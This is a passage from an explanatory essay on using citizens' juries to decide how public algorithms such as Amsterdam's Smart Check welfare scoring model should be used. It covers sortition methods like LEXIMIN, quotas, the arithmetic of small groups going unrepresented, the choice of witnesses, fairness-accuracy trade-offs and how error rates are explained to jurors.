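Even with generous pay, richer and more educated people volunteered at higher rates. Unemployed people, however, were slightly overrepresented among the volunteers, and money mattered more to them than to the others. That is mildly encouraging for a jury about welfare, although it is only one case and few cities could justify paying so much. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also note that a fee can affect someone's social security benefits. If the city deducted the fee from a juror's benefits, the people most directly affected by the algorithm would in effect serve unpaid.

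Jacquet interviewed people who had refused invitations to three Belgian mini-publics, each with an acceptance rate of around 3%. He identified six kinds of reason for refusing: being absorbed in private life, having a schedule clash, feeling unqualified to discuss politics, disliking public meetings, feeling alienated from the political system, and doubting that the event would have any effect on it. None of the organisers paid participants a fee, but all three covered travel costs and arranged childcare, so better logistics would not have persuaded everyone.

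None of these invitations concerned a risk-scoring system, but alienation and doubt about impact would probably weigh more with someone the city had already investigated without cause, especially if the invitation also came from the city.

### What quotas repair

Quotas correct the pool's imbalances by fixing how many panel members must come from each group. A jury of 25 might need 12 or 13 women, for example, and between five and seven people under 30. Organisers normally set quotas for age, gender, area and some measure of education or income. Without them, the imbalance carries through to the panel. At the Lisbon Citizens' Assembly, which had neither stratified selection nor reserved seats, participants more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*

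The Good Council set quotas for 35 categories across nine attributes, and its final panel differed from the Austrian population by an average of only 1.5 percentage points per category. A Swiss assembly in 2025 had similar success with its 2,004 volunteers. The University of Zurich's *Composition* reports that the second draw removed most of the excess of educated people and regular voters, although people with only compulsory schooling and people who rarely vote remained slightly under-represented.

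Quotas control how many people from each group take part, but those who volunteer may differ from the rest of their group. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Good Council* by surveying a separate sample of the Austrian population. People willing to join the council were more politically active and more in favour of redistribution than the public, and the demographic quotas did not remove the difference. The organisers had also set a quota for whether members considered the distribution of wealth in Austria fair, but this evidently did not make the council match the public on closely related opinions.

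One response is to add more quotas on attitudes. Climate Assembly UK selected its members partly by how worried they were about climate change, whereas the French climate convention used only demographic attributes. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė see a case for both approaches, but warn that correcting the balance of opinion can look like manipulation. This is a real risk for a city that wants approval for its own algorithm. If officials set the number of jurors who trust risk scoring, critics will accuse them of choosing the verdict, even if the number came straight from a survey.

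### How LEXIMIN draws the panel

Once the quotas are fixed, finding a panel that satisfies all of them is difficult because they overlap. Replacing a man with a woman may fix the gender balance but upset the balance of age, district and education. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that even deciding whether a suitable panel exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Software can usually find a panel for pools of realistic size.

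A great many possible panels normally meet the quotas, so the organisers also need a rule for choosing among them. Ideally every volunteer would have the same chance of a seat, but the quotas make this impossible. In the Austrian pool, 126 people with only compulsory schooling were competing for about 12 seats and 502 graduates for about eight, so the average chance of a seat had to be about six times as high for the first group.

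LEXIMIN, an algorithm that Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021, makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It searches for a lottery over panels that meet the quotas, and gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance. It then does the same for the next least likely volunteer without lowering the first one's chance, and so on through the rest. Several of the main organisations that run mini-publics use LEXIMIN, and the Good Council used it too.

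A tiny example shows what this achieves. Suppose a jury has two seats, and the quotas require one woman and one man, one from Hillside and one from Riverside. Eight people volunteer:

- one woman from Hillside and one man from Riverside, whom we can call Ada and Ben;
- three women from Riverside;
- three men from Hillside.

Ada can only sit with Ben, since he is the only man from the other district. Each of the three Riverside women can sit with any of the three Hillside men, which makes ten possible pairs in all. If the organisers picked one of these pairs at random, Ada and Ben would each have a 10% chance of serving, and everyone else would have a 30% chance. LEXIMIN instead gives the pair of Ada and Ben a probability of 25% and divides the remaining 75% among the other nine pairs so that all eight people have the same 25% chance of serving.

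LEXIMIN makes the lowest selection chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow. It selects only from the pool of volunteers, so it does nothing for people who never received a letter or threw it away. It also accepts whatever quotas are set and whatever volunteers say about themselves. In a large pool, people who misreport their attributes can sometimes raise their chance of selection almost to certainty.

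### Maximum-entropy selection

A less obvious weakness is that a lottery can give everyone an equal chance and still rule out some possible panels. In the example, many lotteries give everyone a 25% chance. One uses all ten pairs. Another matches each Riverside woman with one particular Hillside man and uses only four pairs, so the other six can never occur. LEXIMIN's standard implementation tends towards the second kind because it builds a fairly short list of panels and stops when the individual chances are right.

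In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) developed MaxEntropy, an algorithm that gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. Drawing random panels from the pool until one meets the quotas would give the same result, but it would take far too long. MaxEntropy instead counts how many suitable panels each partial choice leaves open, and adds people with probabilities proportional to those counts.

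MaxEntropy worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems from organisations in several countries, and its panels contained more varied combinations of attributes than LEXIMIN's. Under certain assumptions about the pool, it also resists misreporting about as well as any method can. However, it gives volunteers less equal chances of selection than LEXIMIN does. Across 47 real cases, the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8.0% under LEXIMIN.

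A variant called FairMaxEntropy is designed to keep each person's chance of selection the same as under LEXIMIN while spreading those chances over as many panels as possible. In the example, it would give the pair of Ada and Ben a 25% chance and each of the nine other pairs about 8.3%. It's slower, and with LEXIMIN's chances as the target, it finished on only 48 of the 86 problems.

The most relevant of these experiments for affected groups tested attributes without a quota. de Azevedo and Gölz removed one attribute at a time from the real problems, ran the algorithms without it, and checked how often the panel still met the missing quotas. For many attributes, LEXIMIN's short list contained no such panel, so the chance was zero. The maximum-entropy methods did better because they don't accidentally rule out panels that meet the missing quotas, though they can't guarantee a seat to an unlisted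 group.

### People who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or fail to appear. The Good Council lost only two of its 50 members and replaced both. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compared dropout rates across 22 Canadian and three American assemblies and found higher rates among young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, and people with little schooling or insecure housing. The researchers suspect ordinary setbacks such as illness, a childcare problem or a late change of shift, which are harder to manage on a low income.

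Organisers keep alternates in reserve to replace members who drop out, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Some select a whole second panel and pay it to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues propose a cheaper method. It uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, it kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates.

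The guarantee holds only if the estimates are right and people drop out independently of one another. A transport strike would break the second assumption. The effect of errors in the estimates depends on the method's goal. Small errors do limited damage if the goal is to minimise the total shortfall from the quotas, but if any missed quota counts as complete failure, a tiny error can lead the method to choose alternates for entirely the wrong group.

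*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) presents a method for choosing a panel that should stay close to its quotas under the worst pattern of dropouts within a chosen distance of the estimates, including patterns in which many people leave together. Organisers can also set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer. The earlier method lacked such limits and often made some volunteers certain to be picked. Bringing the chances closer together makes the quotas harder to keep. Planning for too much error in the estimates also tended to worsen results more than planning for too little. The method still needs a reasonable estimate of who will leave, and it can protect only the groups for which the organisers have set quotas.

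### The arithmetic of absence

Even if everyone accepted and nobody dropped out, a small panel would miss many groups by chance. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the population and the organisers draw *k* people independently. Each draw misses the group with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that the jury has no member of the group is:

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, a randomly selected jury of *k* people has a (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of including none of its members. For a 1% group and a jury of 25, that chance is 0.99^25, or 78%. A 95% chance of including at least one member requires a jury of at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) people, which is 299 for a 1% group.

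| Group's share of the population | Chance of no member, jury of 12 | Jury of 25 | Assembly of 100 | Panel needed for a 95% chance of one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 78% | 37% | 299 |
| 2% | 78% | 60% | 13% | 149 |
| 5% | 54% | 28% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 28% | 7% | almost 0% | 29 |

A panel of 299 is larger than the average deliberative poll, and no citizens' jury comes close.

Amsterdam has roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, or about 3.7% of its residents. A random jury of 25 would include no recipients 39% of the time and two or more only 24% of the time, so a recipient who did get a seat would often be the only one. These figures slightly understate recipients' chances of being included, because the population includes children, who cannot serve. Among adults the share is perhaps 4.5%, which reduces the chance of a jury without recipients to about a third.

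However, Smart Check scored applicants, and most recipients were already receiving benefits before it existed. The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If each came from a different person, the applicants made up about 0.2% of the city, and a jury of 25 would have included none of them around 95% of the time. The model wrongly flagged even fewer people.

An income quota can offset uneven volunteering, but it may still leave a jury without any welfare recipients. Suppose that all of Amsterdam's welfare recipients belong to the poorest quarter of the city's population, and that people in that quarter volunteer at 0.60 times the rate their numbers would predict, as in Austria. Without quotas, recipients would make up only about 2.2% of the pool, and a jury of 25 would include none of them 57% of the time. If the organisers reserve six of the 25 seats for the poorest quarter, where about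 15% of people are recipients, the chance of including none falls to 0.85^6, or 38%. That is almost exactly the chance under a perfect lottery. The quota can't improve on it because poor residents without benefits can fill the reserved seats just as recipients can.

### When a group is large enough for a seat

A selection method could guarantee groups seats instead of giving them a good chance of being included, and a natural standard for this is proportionality. A panel of *k* people representing a population of *n* has one seat for every *n*/*k* people, so any group of that size should have a seat, and a group *q* times as large should have *q* seats.

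For a jury of 25 in Amsterdam, *n*/*k* is 37,600. The city's 35,000 welfare recipients fall just short of this, although they would just qualify if we counted only adults. Any subgroup of them falls well short, including the parents whom the reweighted model treated worse than people without children, and the migrant women on whose behalf Hans de Zwart had raised concerns. Shares shrink quickly when attributes combine. If 4% of residents receive welfare and a quarter of those recipients are migrant women, these women make up 1% of the city and would need a panel of 100 to earn one seat.

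Organisers can't set a quota for every combination of attributes, because six attributes with three values each already produce 729 combinations, far more than there are seats. In *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalaycı and Micha (2026) instead measure how similar any two people are, and require that any sufficiently large group of similar people has someone reasonably close to it on the panel, though that person need not belong to the group. Who counts as close depends on the measure. If it ignores benefit status, a low-paid worker could count as a representative of someone on welfare of the same age and district.

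One proposal is to spread representation over several panels. Suppose one group makes up half the population, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two seats and the next largest gets one, which leaves one seat for the two small groups. If a second panel gives that seat to the small group the first panel left out, every group has its proportional share of the eight seats. Permanent assemblies make this possible. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had one since 2019, with a standing council and a succession of citizens' panels.

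Kalaycı and Micha prove that such sequences can exist while everyone keeps an equal chance of serving at some point. They can ensure that, after each new panel, all the panels so far are reasonably representative when taken together, however many there are. If each separate panel must also be representative, the guarantee they can prove weakens rapidly as the number of panels grows. They also assume that everyone selected will serve, so the problem of refusals remains.

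A group that makes up 1% of the population would be due one seat after four juries of 25. The applicants in the Smart Check pilot would be due one after about 24 juries. That would be of little use to them if the first jury settled the question, because a seat on a later panel about parking or parks would give them no influence over a welfare algorithm. Rotation helps if successive juries review the same system, for instance by checking its error rates every year. This would fit the requirement that affected people can have a decision reopened, but the first jury's choice would still apply to everyone scored before a later jury changed it.

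### The attribute nobody listed

Organisers can set only a handful of quotas, so they have to decide which attributes matter. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, ran two surveys of the British public on this question. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary assembly members and chose the one who would represent them better. Each profile listed gender, age, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region. The researchers varied these at random to estimate how much differing from the respondent on each attribute reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen.

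In the first survey, 1,151 people judged candidates for two assemblies. For a general assembly, where the profiles also showed party affiliation, a different party counted against a candidate more than any demographic difference. For a climate assembly, where the profiles showed concern about climate change instead of party, climate concern mattered most. In the second survey, 576 people judged candidates for a climate assembly from profiles that showed both, and party mattered most, followed by climate concern. Demographics still counted, particularly for young respondents. Among those aged 16 to 29, a difference in age reduced a candidate's chance in the general assembly by about 21 percentage points.

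This does not mean that organisers should replace demographic quotas with political ones. One respondent remarked that ethnicity, gender and disability were not important for representing them personally, but that people from these groups should still be present. The distinction is sensible, because someone may feel well represented by a stranger who shares their opinions and still think that a jury on welfare ought to include people who have lived on it. Respondents also judged single profiles, so we cannot infer from the results which complete panel they would accept as legitimate.

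The study's other experiment tested whether quotas on some attributes also make panels representative on an attribute the organisers left out. Kalayci and colleagues treated the 1,151 respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of several rules, using LEXIMIN for those with quotas. They then measured how much the distribution of climate concern in each panel differed from the pool's. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences in share at each level of concern, which equals the proportion of panel members they would have to replace to match the pool exactly.

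| Selection rule | Average mismatch in climate concern | Equivalent seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no quotas | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic quotas | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Demographic and party quotas | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographic, party and climate-concern quotas | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

The demographic quotas made no useful difference, and adding a quota on party barely helped, even though party and climate concern are moderately correlated in Britain. Only a quota on climate concern itself produced panels that closely matched the pool. These results held when the researchers changed the panel size, the quota tolerances and the selection procedure.

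The test is a little unfair to demographic quotas. They mainly correct for some groups volunteering more than others, but the test used the volunteer pool itself as the standard of comparison, so there was no such imbalance to correct. In a real selection, quotas might well improve the balance of climate concern somewhat. Still, the experiment shows that quotas on related attributes can't be relied on to reproduce the spread of an attribute that has no quota.

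Having been scored by an algorithm is another attribute that organisers do not normally list. Nobody has run this experiment on it, so the effect has to be inferred. Receiving welfare is probably tied more closely to income than climate concern is to party, and income quotas would bring in more people at risk of being scored than an unbalanced pool. But the same mechanism is at work in the Amsterdam calculation, where a quota for the poorest quarter still left a 38% chance of a jury without a single welfare recipient. A jury could therefore match the city on age, gender, district, education and income without including anyone the system had ever scored.

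The remedy in the British experiment was to add the missing attribute to the list. For a welfare algorithm, this would mean asking volunteers whether they have applied for benefits, which some would rather not disclose, and setting a quota for those who say yes. A proportional quota would still give recipients only about one seat in 25, so giving them more would require reserving seats or deliberately over-representing them.

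## Witnesses, briefing material and the question put to the jury

Even a jury that included a welfare recipient would know little about Smart Check beyond what the organisers told it. Somebody has to write the question, choose the speakers and prepare the reading, mostly before the jurors first meet. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody et al., 2020) cites research indicating that the information members of mini-publics receive influences their opinions more than any other part of the process. These decisions therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the lottery.

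### Writing the charge

The charge sets the problem and tells jurors what kind of answer to produce. Pop Stefanija and Heyman list the features of a suitable topic: it should be a real problem that concerns a wider community, involve a choice between values, and have no obviously right or purely technical answer. A bias trade-off fits this description well, but the wording still determines how many of the five decisions about Smart Check the jury can make. The city could have asked any of these questions:

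- Which measure of fairness should Smart Check satisfy?
- Should the city use Smart Check, and if so, on what conditions?
- How should the city choose which welfare applications to investigate?

A jury asked only for a measure of fairness would have to take the system for granted. Asking whether to use Smart Check lets jurors reject it but doesn't invite them to propose an alternative. The broadest question lets them consider caseworkers, random checks or a short list of published rules. But that question is only about investigations, so it would exclude Hans de Zwart's suggestion of an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits and have not applied.

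The evidence a jury hears can also narrow its answers, even when the question looks open. In January 1999, a jury of 14 people advised Edinburgh's council on how to reduce the city's air pollution. The witnesses gave evidence on the five measures in the council's strategy. Jurors could presumably have proposed a sixth, but they would have had much less evidence about it.

### How organisers find witnesses

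Many juries have an oversight panel that agrees the scope of the evidence, suggests witnesses and sometimes checks what the witnesses plan to present. Roberts and colleagues recommend that panel members hold a range of positions on the issue. A panel whose members all favour risk scoring might not think to invite someone who wants to ban it.

Roberts and colleagues prefer ways of choosing witnesses that give jurors more control. They consider it worst for the commissioning body to recommend witnesses and slightly better for the oversight panel to do so. It is better still for jurors to decide how to identify witnesses or to pick them from a list of willing candidates, and best for jurors to name the people they want to hear. If Amsterdam had recommended the witnesses for a jury on Smart Check, it would have chosen who explained the faults of its own model.

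Organisers often have little choice of witnesses. Roberts and colleagues compared three Scottish juries on wind farms with nine other projects on energy and the environment. The Scottish juries met in 2013 and 2014 and had 47 members in total. Each heard one neutral witness, two who supported wind farms and two who opposed them. The organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, all of them men, and took one from the oversight panel because nobody else was available. None of the projects paid witnesses for their time, which may favour people whose employers want them to appear.

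The organisers asked the witnesses to keep their material simple and to help jurors understand the topic. Each spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. The organisers asked to see the slides in advance, but no witness sent them, and some of the talks were too complex. In later interviews, four of the seven witnesses doubted that jurors could learn much in the time. They considered their own evidence sound and complained about their opponents' evidence. Jurors and other witnesses also questioned whether the neutral witness was really neutral, and the format included no opponent to challenge him.

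### The Brussels jury on rationing electricity

Pop Stefanija and Heyman held a citizens' jury in Brussels on an imagined AI system that would decide which households received electricity, and how much, during a brownout, when there is too little power for everyone. The system had no dataset, model or deployment plan.

Online and street campaigns attracted about 100 volunteers, and the organisers used a sortition algorithm to select 20 of them. Nobody was invited at random, and jurors cited an existing interest in AI or civic processes as a motive. The jury met for three paid eight-hour sessions at weekends. Fourteen people attended the first session, 12 the second and nine the last, so fewer than half of the 20 selected took part in the final decisions.

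An outside organisation specialising in public participation ran the sessions, about a third of which were devoted to learning. Jurors received an information pack and heard two academic witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Members of local energy-sharing initiatives could in principle have testified but did not. The researchers attribute this to logistics and to their own assumptions about what counts as expertise.

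Early in the planning, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. They accepted that the question was legitimate, but they were working within a project about AI. They had also adopted guidance ethics, an approach that focuses on how to introduce a technology responsibly and leaves no room to ask whether to introduce it. One juror complained in a questionnaire that the main bias in the process was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

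The jurors wrote short utopian or dystopian stories about life with the system, and the team illustrated these with an AI image generator. In another exercise, the jurors had to decide which of two fictional types of household should have priority, knowing very little about either. They appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity, and seem to have concluded that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system. They repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would make decisions, but the researchers had no definite answers.

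The jury produced lists of priority households and values, along with seven principles. The system must:

1. guarantee everyone's primary needs;
2. redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people;
3. not cut off anyone's supply without validating the situation;
4. exclude certain discriminatory data;
5. collect and process as little data as it can while still working properly;
6. give access to its algorithms, in ordinary language, so that people can audit them;
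7. take users' objections into account.

Few people would object to any of these principles, but an engineer could not tell from the list which should give way when they conflict. During a brownout, it may be impossible to meet everyone's needs. The system would also need personal data to identify the disadvantaged people it should favour, which conflicts with collecting as little data as possible.

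Pop Stefanija and Heyman think the jury succeeded in treating ordinary residents as people with relevant knowledge, teaching them enough to discuss the subject, and bringing out their values before the design was settled. But they concede that the list resembles the abstract principles experts usually write, and that their own framing and choice of witnesses narrowed the discussion. They suggest the results might be more concrete with a more mature technology.

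The vagueness probably came more from the lack of a specific system to examine than from the researchers' ban on rejecting AI, since jurors who were free to reject it would still have had no error rates to discuss. But the ban also means that nobody can cite the seven principles as evidence that the jurors wanted such a system.

### A balanced talk can still steer

A small British jury suggests that better balance among the witnesses would not be enough to solve the problem. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, describe a one-day jury of 12 people in the summer of 2019. The jurors had to agree on criteria for trustworthy data-driven systems, such as voice assistants and facial recognition. Two of the researchers served as the expert witnesses and the third as the facilitator.

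The jurors first drew up 11 criteria without expert help, mostly about transparency, personal control and regulation. Helen Kennedy then presented five benefits and five risks of such systems. The last risk was that people defer to a system because it appears objective. Most of the questions afterwards were about this risk. The jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of them directly related to this risk. One was that a system should always have human oversight.

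When the jurors ranked all 17 criteria individually, none of the new ones reached the top five. But the talk still seems to have influenced the joint list of five criteria for ethical and trustworthy systems that the jurors agreed on at the end of the day. The fifth was that there should always be "human fail-safes".

This was a single jury, so we cannot know what the same people would have written if Kennedy had finished with privacy instead. It is reasonable for jurors to change their minds in response to evidence. Excessive trust in computers is a real problem, and the jurors may have improved their list by adding it. But something as arbitrary as the order of a talk could also affect the result. Organisers could test this by running two or more juries in parallel on the same charge, with different witnesses or a different order of topics. If the verdicts differed, the presentation might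 be responsible.

The facilitator, Robin Steedman, also helped to shape the criteria by condensing jurors' longer remarks into the short phrases that went on the list, as Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge. They doubt that any choice of expert or facilitator would remove such effects, and call for researchers to be open about them. They published the slides and notes from their own talks.

A briefing can also mislead by omission. Kennedy and colleagues mention that the UK's data protection regulator also acknowledged that emphasising AI systems' accuracy but not their limitations may have led jurors in its juries on explaining AI decisions to undervalue explanations.

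### Opposing witnesses, chosen witnesses and people with experience

Organisers can balance a slanted witness with an opposing one. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, observed that participants feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that experts disagree. But all the Scottish witnesses disliked the paired-opponent format, and most thought it too simple for an issue with more than two sides. It would also be too simple for Smart Check, since informed people did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents. Roberts and colleagues recommend having several witnesses answer questions together, which would help jurors find out whether the witnesses disagree about facts or about values.

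Jurors can also call witnesses themselves. In South Australia in 2016, a jury of 50 on the nuclear industry picked its experts from 85 people who had made submissions to a public inquiry. A later jury of 350 on the same subject chose from 200 candidates, 40 of whom the jurors had added. But people new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, or may choose witnesses who agree with them. For two juries on infrastructure in Victoria, the oversight panel chose the witnesses for the first day and the jurors chose the later ones. This is a sensible compromise, though it needs gaps between sessions, which those juries had because they met for six days over three months. With such gaps in Amsterdam, a juror who wondered how the model treated parents would have had time to request the figures.

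People with direct experience rarely testify. The oversight panel for the Scottish juries invited none, although at least half of the witnesses later said that hearing from residents would have strengthened the sessions. One thought jurors would pay more attention to someone who spoke as they did. Other witnesses considered such people unqualified. Applicants may be less qualified to say how often a model makes mistakes, but a jury on Smart Check would most need them to describe what it is like to have an investigator arrive unannounced or to wait for a late payment, which jurors can't learn from error rates.

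A moving story can distort a decision as well as inform it, particularly if every story is about the same kind of error. The jury should therefore also hear from someone whose mistake the city missed and who later had to repay the money. Such testimony would partly make up for the likely absence of recipients from a small jury, though it would not give them a vote.

Jurors also need help judging what they hear. Some organisers begin with exercises in weighing competing arguments. The Scottish juries had two "information officers", who used the witnesses' talks and the handbook to answer factual questions on the second day. They helped jurors deal with complexity, but they were members of the organising team and could have swayed the discussion. Some of the other projects recorded and published the testimony, which at least allows outsiders to find errors.

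### Choices that a trade-off curve leaves out

Good witnesses may not help if the organisers have already reduced the problem to a choice between lower accuracy and a larger gap in error rates between groups. Engineers often present a bias trade-off as a curve on which each point is a version of the model, and accuracy falls as the gap narrows. The jury's task is to choose a point. The curve holds fixed the data, the labels, what happens to people who are flagged, and the decision to use a model at all, so a jury that sees only the curve cannot ask for any of these to change.

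Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, develops a general version of this criticism. Fairness measures conflict when base rates differ between groups, and those differences often reflect past and present disadvantage. The conflict matters so much because unfavourable decisions harm the people who receive them. Most technical work on fairness examines only the decision itself. Green argues for reforms before the decision to reduce the differences between groups, and after it to reduce the harm.

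In the example of pretrial detention in the United States, even a perfectly accurate risk score, which would remove the conflict, would send a larger share of black defendants to jail, because social conditions have put them at higher risk of reoffending. Better access to education, welfare and housing could reduce that difference. Courts could also detain fewer people, whatever their scores. According to Green, several places have stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending.

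This approach suggests options for Amsterdam that do not appear on any curve. Smart Check's label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud, so clearer forms or help completing them might have reduced the number of applications worth investigating, and perhaps the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city could also have changed what happened after a flag. If flagged applicants only got a phone call about a missing document, a false positive would take up a few minutes of their time, and it would matter much less which group received more of them. A jury could also have asked the city to recheck its labels before anyone debated fairness measures.

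Green's title overstates what this can achieve. A welfare department can't remove the inequalities behind different base rates, so the mathematical conflict remains, although the department can decide how to treat the people it flags. Green accepts that the narrower methods are appropriate when the differences do not reflect social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen it. For other cases, the argument extends Wong's. If people should choose a fairness measure democratically, they should also decide democratically whether to use an algorithm at all.

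### How much accuracy fairness costs

Reducing disparities may also lower accuracy less than people expect. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the loss of accuracy in four settings where there was not enough help for everyone who needed it.

| Setting | What the model selects | Groups compared |
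|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of jail, for mental-health outreach | White and non-white residents |
| San Jose, California | Rental buildings for safety inspections | Higher-income and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students well above the usual age for their year, and others |
| DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site | 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded | High-poverty schools and others |

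The researchers wanted each programme to reach the same share of those in need in every group, which means equalising the false negative rate. None of the original models did this. In Kansas, the share reached was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own threshold, keeping the total number of places fixed, and tested the result on data from a later period. The disparities fell substantially, and precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, changed by at most one percentage point in any setting.

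Suppose, for example, that a programme has 100 places, and 200 people in Hillside and 200 in Riverside need one. The model selects 60 people from Hillside and 40 from Riverside. In each district, 60% of those selected need help, so the programme reaches 36 people in need in Hillside and 24 in Riverside. The organisers then give the places of the ten lowest-scoring people selected in Hillside to the ten next-highest scorers in Riverside. If six people in each group of ten need help, the programme reaches 30 people in need in each district, and precision stays at 60%. If only five of the ten people added in Riverside need help, precision falls to 59%.

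The exchange loses little accuracy because people just above one threshold are about as likely to need help as people just below the other. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that this is common when places are scarce and the model selects only people with high scores. They expect larger losses when a programme selects more of the population, or when the data predict need much better for one group than for another.

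Smart Check is a less favourable case because the original model flagged a large share of applicants, not only those with the highest scores, and selected them for scrutiny rather than help. Separate thresholds would also have depended on nationality, and Green notes that setting them by race would often break American discrimination law.

Later research is mixed. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites cases in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested standard corrections on systems that warn colleges about struggling students, under the constraints that apply when a vendor controls the model. It found that a correction could satisfy the fairness measures on a dashboard while the actual burden of errors stayed the same or got worse.

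So a jury should ask for measurements, preferably on recent cases, of how much performance the system before it loses when made fairer, rather than assume that the loss is large or zero. It should also ask what the engineers tried besides moving the threshold.

### Keeping the question answerable

Organisers can reasonably reply that a jury has only a few days and the commissioning body has limited powers. If jurors on a welfare algorithm spend their time redesigning the education system, the city will choose the fairness measure itself. The Forest of Dean jury was able to settle on a hospital site partly because it had a short list of locations.

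The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a general division of labour in which citizens decide the aims of policy and experts work out the means. This would keep a jury's task manageable, but citizens often care about the means too. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop partly because of how it used personal data, and a jury confined to aims could not have raised that objection.

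It would be better to limit the jury's charge to what the commissioning body has the power to do. Amsterdam could have abandoned Smart Check, changed what happened after a flag, rechecked the labels or adjusted the threshold. A charge could have covered all of these options and excluded national benefits law, which would have made it broader than the Brussels question but still finite. Restricting the charge also doesn't guarantee a usable answer. In Brussels, the researchers ruled out the most basic question and still received general principles.

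The charge could also have two stages. Jurors would first decide whether the city should use the system. Whatever their answer, they would then say which conditions it should meet if the city goes ahead, so that officials have guidance even after a refusal. But the city might publicise the conditions and ignore the refusal, so the jury should insist on publishing the two together.

One jury could also define the question for the next. The South Australian jury of 50 identified the issues for a statewide public consultation, and the jury of 350 then considered the responses and weighed the options. Together the two juries took nine and a half days, which would be hard to justify for most algorithms. A smaller version might give jurors one weekend to revise the charge and a second to answer it.

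### Explaining error rates to jurors

Whatever question they are asked, jurors need to understand which errors affect which groups, and accurate figures can give quite different impressions of this. The original Smart Check model missed 261 applications worth investigating per 1,000 Dutch applicants and 243 per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, which looks nearly equal. But it missed 56% of the Dutch applications worth investigating and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. A briefing should give both sets of figures and explain that they differ because the first is measured against all applicants and the second against only the applications worth investigating.

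One way to do this would be to show jurors 1,000 applicants from each group as coloured squares, with one colour for each of the four outcomes, so that they could see which squares each fairness measure compares. Participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of how lay people choose between fairness measures, found colour coding helpful, and some asked for plain bar or pie charts. They also liked seeing the results update as they made changes, although some found the task mentally demanding. *Help or Hinder?* (2023) compared two similar visual tools for combining rankings, only one of which displayed fairness measures. People using the tool that displayed them were more accurate on key fairness tasks, but the researchers also found risks in such displays.

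In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), people understood a rule about equal false negative rates less well than the other fairness definitions tested. Education strongly predicted comprehension. The people who understood the definitions least also expressed the least negative feelings about them, so organisers should not take a lack of objections as informed agreement. This matters particularly for a jury with education quotas, because the members recruited to fill them may be the least likely to understand a poor explanation.

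A show of hands is not a good test of whether jurors understand a witness. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) presents a fairness dashboard for recruitment and tests it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. It finds that people asked to interpret fairness measures do not always understand them, and recommends short comprehension checks instead of asking users how confident they feel. A jury could easily use such checks. After a witness explains the false positive rate, for example, jurors might have to say which applicants it counts, and the witness would explain it again if many got it wrong.

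The same researchers also suggest giving more weight to the preferences of people who understand the measures better. That would be a mistake for a jury, because comprehension rises with education and the weighting would give graduates back much of the influence that the quotas had taken away. It is fairer to respond to poor comprehension results by improving the briefing.

These studies tested people who had not spent several days questioning witnesses, so they may underestimate what jurors can learn. The people who now make these choices do not always understand them well either. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 practitioners who worked on Dutch public-sector algorithms, ten of them in social security. They found that policy-makers and the staff who use such systems often lack the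 skills to interpret the systems' limitations, and rely on developers to decide questions of fairness. After a few days of good explanations, a jury might understand a system's errors better than some of the officials responsible for it.

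## Discussion and voting: does deliberation give minority members an equal hearing

Once jurors understand a system's errors, they have to discuss them and settle on an answer. A welfare recipient who won a seat on a jury about Smart Check might still speak less than the other members, be interrupted more often and be outvoted.

### From small groups to a verdict

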